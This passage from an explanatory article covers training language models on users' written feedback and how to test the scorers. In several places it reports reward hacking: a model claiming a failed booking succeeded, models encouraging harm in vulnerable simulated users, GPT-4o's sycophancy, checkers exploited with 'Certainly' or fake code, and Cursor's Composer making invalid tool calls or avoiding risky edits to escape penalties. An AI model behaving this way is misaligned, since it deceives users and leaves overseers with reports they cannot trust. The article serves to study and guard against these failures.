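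The critiques often contained the solution. In one published example, the critique of a failed maze attempt lists every square on the way to the exit. A much stronger model wrote the critiques for a weaker one, and few users' comments are that helpful. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) found that the form of the critique also matters. Critiques that followed the model's reasoning step by step beat a right-or-wrong reward by 16 points and showing the model a reference solution by 5.

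### Messages from real users

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used what people really typed next in conversations with chatbots. For each word of the answer, their method compares how probable the word was originally with how probable it becomes once the model has seen the user's next message:

advantage of a word = log(probability with the message / probability without it).

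In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains "I said YES or NO only". Given the complaint, the superfluous words become less probable, so training discourages them. If a word's probability falls from 50% to 10%, its advantage is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.6. This penalizes particular words instead of the whole answer, without anyone scoring the complaint.

Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations modestly raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions from 83.9% to 85.0%. The conversations came from a collection filtered for signs of feedback, which keeps about 3% of the original data. With unfiltered conversations, the two figures were 50.7% and 84.5%, and performance on hard prompts fell slightly. The study's tasks are easier than Song and colleagues' puzzles in some respects and harder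 in others, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from using real users.

This method also has an implicit reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises whatever hidden reward the user's messages reflect.

### Human critiques as lessons for a reward model

Another option is to keep the numeric reward and use the comments to train the reward model that produces it. Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. Training usually rewards them only for the right choice, and with only two options, a model can choose correctly by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those from one smaller reward model.

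They therefore compared each critique with the reasons that human annotators had written for the same pair in the HelpSteer3 dataset. A language model extracts the main points from both and calculates an F1 score for the overlap. If the annotator made two points and the reward model made three, including both of the annotator's, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. With only one point in common, F1 is 0.4. The training reward is

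- 0 if the choice is wrong,
- 1 if the choice is right but F1 is 0.5 or lower,
- 1 + λ if the choice is right and F1 is above 0.5,

with λ between 0 and 1, and −1 for a badly formatted reply. Having the human reasons made a large difference to checking the critiques. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5-mini judged 86% of critiques correctly by comparing them with the annotators' points and 49% when it had to judge them unaided.

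Few datasets contain written reasons, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus where reasons were missing. Omitting the bonus only for pairs without reasons did worse than never using it, probably because equally good work then received different rewards depending on the dataset.

For the 7-billion-parameter version, the seven benchmark scores average 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its scores.) The difference was larger between policies trained with the two reward models. Four judge models preferred answers from the critique-taught model's policy 52% of the time and answers from the ordinary model's policy 39% of the time. The preferred answers were also shorter.

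*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) gives a second reason to teach the scorer with words. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert and gave each short story a long written assessment and a score. Ye and Benton trained a small reward model to reproduce the assessments, and trained the policy on the reward model's scores. This method achieved about 80% of the improvement that came from training on the expert's own scores, with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings. A reward model trained on the scores alone was much less robust, and the policy soon learned to write stories that this reward model overrated.

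### One score per quality

A builder who wants to keep more of the comment but still needs numbers can score each quality separately. Luo and colleagues' two examples then no longer look the same:

| Comment | Content | Brevity | Spelling | Equal weights | Formal letter | Quick message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| redundant but correct | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| compact, many typos | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

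The last two columns both give content a weight of 0.5. For the letter, spelling gets 0.4 and brevity 0.1, and for the message these two weights are swapped. The scores and weights are invented, but they show the main benefit of separate scores, which is that a builder can change the weights for each kind of task without collecting new comments. The builder still has to decide how much each quality counts, because training sometimes has to trade one against another.

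A weighted sum also lets elegant prose make up for a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues' reward avoids this by adding the bonus only when the choice is right. Without that condition, the average score fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and training stalled in its later stages. Group normalisation can also distort the reward if it is applied to each quality before they are added up, because a quality on which the answers barely differ then gets as much influence as one on which they differ widely.

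Most comments mention only one or two qualities. Suppose a user complains only about typos, which gives a score of 0.4 on one of three qualities. Averaging only what she mentioned gives 0.4, counting the other two as 0 gives 0.13, and filling them in with a typical 0.9 gives 0.73. The last is probably closest to what she thinks, since people tend to mention what stands out, but it requires knowing the typical scores for that kind of task.

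With the feedback-conditional policy, whoever writes the praise decides how to weigh one quality against another. Someone who wants a formal letter can ask for an answer that would be called "correct, with perfect spelling". This is an advantage when users want different things.

### Who now interprets the comment

None of these methods removes the need to understand hedges and sarcasm. The feedback-conditional policy comes closest, because it learns which answers draw the comment "I think the code is good" without needing a numeric value for it. But when the builder later asks for an answer that would draw "The code is good", the hedged comments help only to the extent that the model treats the two phrases as related.

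The model could even learn some sarcasm without labels. If people write "oh, brilliant" almost only about failures, it will associate those words with failures. Sarcasm can still cause errors in step 3, where someone has to choose the praise. In the earlier example of 200 comments, 40 of the 140 that contained praise were sarcastic, so a policy asked for output that earns generic praise would still fail 29% of the time. A specific phrase that nobody uses sarcastically, such as "it passed all my tests", is safer.

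Methods that have the model reread its answer in light of the comment depend much more on the model's understanding. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that the guidance can become counterproductive if the critique is noisy or the model can't yet use it. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a raw report of failure often doesn't reveal which decision caused the failure. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can also learn to follow even incorrect critiques.

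Such mistakes are harder to find than a bad entry in a word list. With VADER, anyone can look up the score for "not great" and see that it is too low. Here the misreading is spread over many small changes in probability. Kleine Buening and colleagues' word-by-word advantages help somewhat, because a builder can display them. When a user asked for a more formal email, words like "Hey" had large negative values, and when the next message was unrelated, the values were close to zero. To test for trouble with sarcasm, a builder could add "oh, brilliant" as the user's reply to answers known to have failed and check that the advantages are negative.

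### When a number is still better

Tayal and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear when verbal feedback improves learning. Results so far favour it when comments explain what went wrong and the policy rarely succeeds on its own. If most users write only "good" or "not great", converting their comments to numbers loses little information, and a score with a recorded variance is easier to check.

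A number also makes sense where a reliable test exists, such as whether code passes its unit tests. Song and colleagues kept such rewards even while training on critiques. The judge in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) likewise gives both a reward and a written comment. Picking the best of several answers and setting a minimum standard require a score or at least a ranking. So does training on far more answers than people can comment on, and for that a reward model can learn from critiques and then score answers to train the policy.

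Training directly on comments also gives hostile users a way to influence the model. A builder can cap the numeric reward from any one comment, but a free-text message can describe exactly the behaviour its author wants to instil. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish benign from adversarial messages. In a product open to the public, a builder should at least filter messages before training on them, and use numeric scores from a separate source to compare the policy before and after training.

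## Testing the scores and watching their effect on training

A builder can find many scoring mistakes before training by giving the scorer comments that differ in only one word or phrase. Any difference in their scores must then come from that word or phrase or from the scorer's inconsistency.

### Ten pairs from five comments

Take five comments on the same summary: "very good", "good", "I think it's good", "somewhat good" and "not bad". They make ten pairs. The builder shows each pair to 100 people from the group that will use the product, along with the original request, and asks which comment suggests the better summary. The same people also guess what mark out of 100 each writer would give. These are invented results for a scorer with several faults:

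| Comment | People's average mark | Scorer's mark |
|---|---|---|
| very good | 85 | 90 |
| good | 74 | 75 |
| I think it's good | 71 | 55 |
| somewhat good | 58 | 60 |
| not bad | 59 | 75 |

| Pair | People who chose the first | Scorer's mark for the first minus the second |
|---|---|---|
| very good / good | 85% | +15 |
| very good / I think it's good | 89% | +35 |
| very good / somewhat good | 98% | +30 |
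| very good / not bad | 97% | +15 |
| good / I think it's good | 60% | +20 |
| good / somewhat good | 88% | +15 |
| good / not bad | 86% | 0 |
| I think it's good / somewhat good | 83% | −5 |
| I think it's good / not bad | 80% | −20 |
| somewhat good / not bad | 45% | −15 |

People had a clear preference in eight pairs. The scorer ranked five of these the same way, tied one and reversed two. The tie and both reversals involve either "I think", which lowered the value when it should have lowered the weight, or "not bad", which the scorer scores the same as "good". Counting a tie as half right, the scorer matches 66% of the individual choices. Always picking the majority's choice would match 82%, so the builder should judge the scorer against 82% rather than 100%.

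People's marks can reveal errors in the scorer's spacing that the comparisons alone can't. People put "good" 16 points above "somewhat good" and 11 below "very good", while the scorer puts 15 points on each side. On people's marks, a policy that always earns "good" therefore averages 74, and one that alternates between "very good" and "somewhat good" averages 71.5, but the scorer gives both an average of 75.

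To test whether scores have the right sign, the builder adds comments that look like praise but aren't, such as "not good", "a table would have been good" and "thanks for trying". To test stability, the builder rewords a comment without changing its meaning ("Good summary", "This is a good summary") and scores each version several times. If scores differ by 2 points between repeated runs and by 12 between rewordings, the scorer can't reliably distinguish "good" from "very good", which people place only 11 points apart.

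Agreement between the testers doesn't prove they are right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and checking for agreement won't remove it. If everyone does the test at the end of a long shift, a second group should repeat it at another time.

### How many comparisons to collect

Suppose the old scorer matches 80% of people's choices, and the builder wants to know if an update has lowered this to 70%. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, use the standard formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two shares:

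standard error = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of comparisons for each version. For a test at the usual 5% level to detect a real fall four times out of five, the fall has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That gives

*n* = 2.8² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290.

With ten pairs judged once each, the margin of error around 80% is about 25 points either way, so the test can reveal a major fault but not a 10-point drop.

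Testing both versions on the same comparisons takes fewer comparisons than testing each version on a separate set. If the update gets 12 in every 100 newly wrong and 2 newly right, about 100 comparisons are enough, because the 86 with the same result no longer add noise. Ten answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of ten people. If each person gives ten answers, and those answers have a correlation of 0.1, the builder has to multiply the total by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The pairs should also vary, since 290 judgments of the same ten pairs are weak evidence about other comments.

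### Testing on recorded reactions

Real reactions are messier than these sentences, so the scorer also needs a test on recorded ones, sorted by kind. Kongsilp (2026) did this in *Learning through Discernment* with 2,622 reactions from simulated shoppers. One scorer counted 15.8% of polite complaints and polite give-ups as successes. Its replacement, which first checks whether the reaction contains a clear verdict, did so for only 1.0%. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70% for the older scorer. The comparison makes the replacement look somewhat better than it is, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the older scorer fail on these shoppers.

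When Kongsilp left one type of task out of the older scorer's training and then tested the scorer on that type, it mistook between 0.5% and 8.1% of the negative reactions for positive ones, depending on the type. It did worst on booking and ordering. A single average can hide a weak spot like this, so builders should report errors by type of task as well as by type of reaction.

### Checking scores against known outcomes

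A scorer can classify every comment correctly and still reward failures. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database that the agent was supposed to change. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. The scorer correctly classified the thanks as approval. The agent had failed in 80% of the conversations that the scorer accepted.

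To catch this, the builder needs outcomes that don't depend on the comment, such as unit tests, booking records or a return some days later. Where none exist, the builder can create failures on purpose. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model damage good answers in small ways, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user instead of only inactive ones. A manual check found that 92% of the damaged technical answers were wrong, but only 59% of the creative ones were. The method therefore suits tasks with clear mistakes.

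The builder then averages the scores separately for known successes and known failures. Within each group, the next step is to compare answers that differ in something the policy controls, such as length, tone or agreement with the user. Random errors average out in these comparisons, while systematic ones remain. Here is an invented result for tone:

| | Plain answer | Cheerful answer |
|---|---|---|
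| succeeded | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| failed | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Successes score higher than failures in both columns, so this scorer would pass a quick check. But users forgive a cheerful failure much more readily than a plain one, and the excess in the score is largest where quality is lowest, as it is with sarcasm.

Such patterns do more damage than random mistakes because a policy can learn to produce them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models learned to use the word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write fake code with a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker had wrongly accepted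 very few answers at the start, so a low initial error rate does not rule out this kind of failure.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also found that errors shift as the policy improves. The outcome check therefore has to continue during training, on fresh answers.

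### Two ways to earn more praise

The average reward in the tone example is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*,

where *s* is the share of tasks that succeed, *a* is the average score for a success and *b* the average score for a failure. The builder wants training to raise *s*, but raising *a* or *b* earns reward too. A plain policy that succeeds half the time averages 0.50. If it never failed, it would average 0.70. If it became cheerful and fixed nothing, it would average 0.725, so training would favour the change of tone over perfect work.

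A policy can also change who reacts. According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), some answers draw more reactions than others, and silence doesn't imply dissatisfaction. Suppose two answers each satisfy 80% of users, but 2% of the satisfied users react to one and 1% to the other. Counting reactions would give the first answer twice the reward. Users are also usually silent about whether they are satisfied. *WildReward* (2026) classes about 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages to chatbots as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Some of the complaints were about chatbots correctly refusing sensitive requests.

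Sycophancy, in its narrow sense, means agreeing with a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training increases it. Idealised training with a penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers get larger multipliers on average than other answers (a positive covariance between agreement and *e*^(β*r*)).

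A few extreme scores can reverse the direction of training. In this invented example, half of the original answers agree with a false belief and half correct it. Corrections always score 1. Agreement scores 0 nineteen times out of twenty and 5 the other time, when a user praises the answer effusively.

| Strength of training, β | Share that agrees | Share that agrees if rewards are capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|
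| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 33% |

Agreement has a lower average reward, 0.25 against 1, but strong training still makes it dominant because rewards are weighted exponentially, and *e*⁵ is about 148 while *e*¹ is only 2.7. Capping the rewards prevents this, but it won't help if agreement earns more on average. A cap also removes the difference in reward between a very good answer and an extraordinary one.

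### Love reactions and thumbs-up

The clearest evidence from a real product comes from Meta, where Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to attract "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the real rate of love reactions.

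They then trained three versions of the policy that differed only in the weight on predicted love reactions. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

| Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The 28% gain is well beyond chance, but it means 1.28 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%.

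The answers became more cheerful, and both love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The one with the higher weight also started saying goodbye for no reason, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and repeated its farewells to a user who was typing gibberish. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy trained on its scores produced farewells. The 0.95 correlation did not reveal this problem because none of those ten versions had trained on the reward model's scores.

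A more public failure came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no figures, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

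Testing before launch failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the positive results. A trial that counts thumbs-up can't reveal that a policy has learned to attract them.

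Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on feedback from simulated users. When its booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and rated the lie well. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users whose descriptions suggested that they would reward it, even when those users were just 2% of the total. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected little wrong. The researchers designed the vulnerable users, so the experiment shows that this behaviour is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is in products.

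### Learning from deployed conversations

Written reactions contain more information than hearts, but training on them has had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of chatbot conversations. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and on inspection, the researchers found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request.

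They also trained models on the reactions. Encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones barely changed one model's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. Its score on the harder WildBench fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the collection. They then had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers and trained on the rewrites. Compared with rewriting from scratch, showing the stronger model the user's complaint raised MT-Bench scores in three of four settings but lowered WildBench scores in all four.

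Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that part of the problem lies in the evaluation. In their experiment with damaged answers, a small model repaired 78% with feedback and 43% without it, while a larger model repaired 96% and 86%. When only the version with feedback had fixed the fault, an LLM judge preferred that version in 81% of the small model's cases but only 55% of the larger model's. With real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. These last two figures are less reliable, because the automatic check of whether a fault was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on real data. The results for damaged answers are still a good reason not to rely on an LLM judge as the only independent measure.

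Scores on different benchmarks can also move in opposite directions, so a builder who checks only one may miss a decline. The method by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which learns from users' next messages, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.9% to 46.1%, but the model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

The coding tool Cursor has trained its Composer model on live users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Daily Dose of DS, which dates the work to March 2026, lists both signals as examples of what the reward measures, so the gains are not an independent check.

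Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. The developers had been discarding examples in which a tool call (a request to read a file or run a command) was invalid, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Dropping doubtful or sarcastic comments carries a similar risk. If a policy can influence which comments get dropped, it can avoid penalties by causing comments about its failures to be dropped.

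Kongsilp followed small models that trained every night on the attempts a scorer had accepted. Across 97 two-week runs in a simulated shop, the share of failures among the accepted attempts had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence. Of 20 runs that used a separate scorer of users' reactions, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with 3 points or fewer out of 100. But a strict scorer wasn't enough by itself to keep scores up. Four runs with the strictest scorer trained on very few but mostly correct examples and scored 53 to 60 points after two weeks, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60.

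### Signs of trouble and responses

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| praise rises while task success stays flat | friendlier or more agreeable answers | lower the weight on reactions |
| one phrase or habit spreads quickly | the phrase happened to accompany praise | remove the link from the reward model's data |
| more comments end up unscored or discarded | the policy avoids being judged | score a sample by hand and count real failures |
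| fewer attempts, more questions or refusals | the policy avoids risky work | reward completed work and track attempts |
| praise rises sharply in one small group | the policy treats that group differently | read those conversations and report results by group |

To see the first of these signs, the builder needs a measure that isn't used in training or in choosing between versions, such as hidden tests, blind ratings by experts or a record of whether users came back with the same problem. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall in success from 80% to 70% takes about 290 tasks for each version. For sycophancy, the builder can write questions that contain a false belief and count how often the policy agrees with it. If this count starts to rise, the builder can subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing.

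The simplest remedy is to change the weight on reactions, which Han and colleagues found effective. The builder trains several versions with different weights and chooses the largest weight at which the independent measure doesn't fall. Han and colleagues also suggest counting love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a useless answer can't score well by being charming. Besides capping rewards, the builder should let verified outcomes override reactions wherever users can't see the result.

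The builder should decide before training what would stop a release, because good user ratings are hard to argue with afterwards. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the trial results look good, and will give more weight to the judgment of people who have spent time talking to the model.
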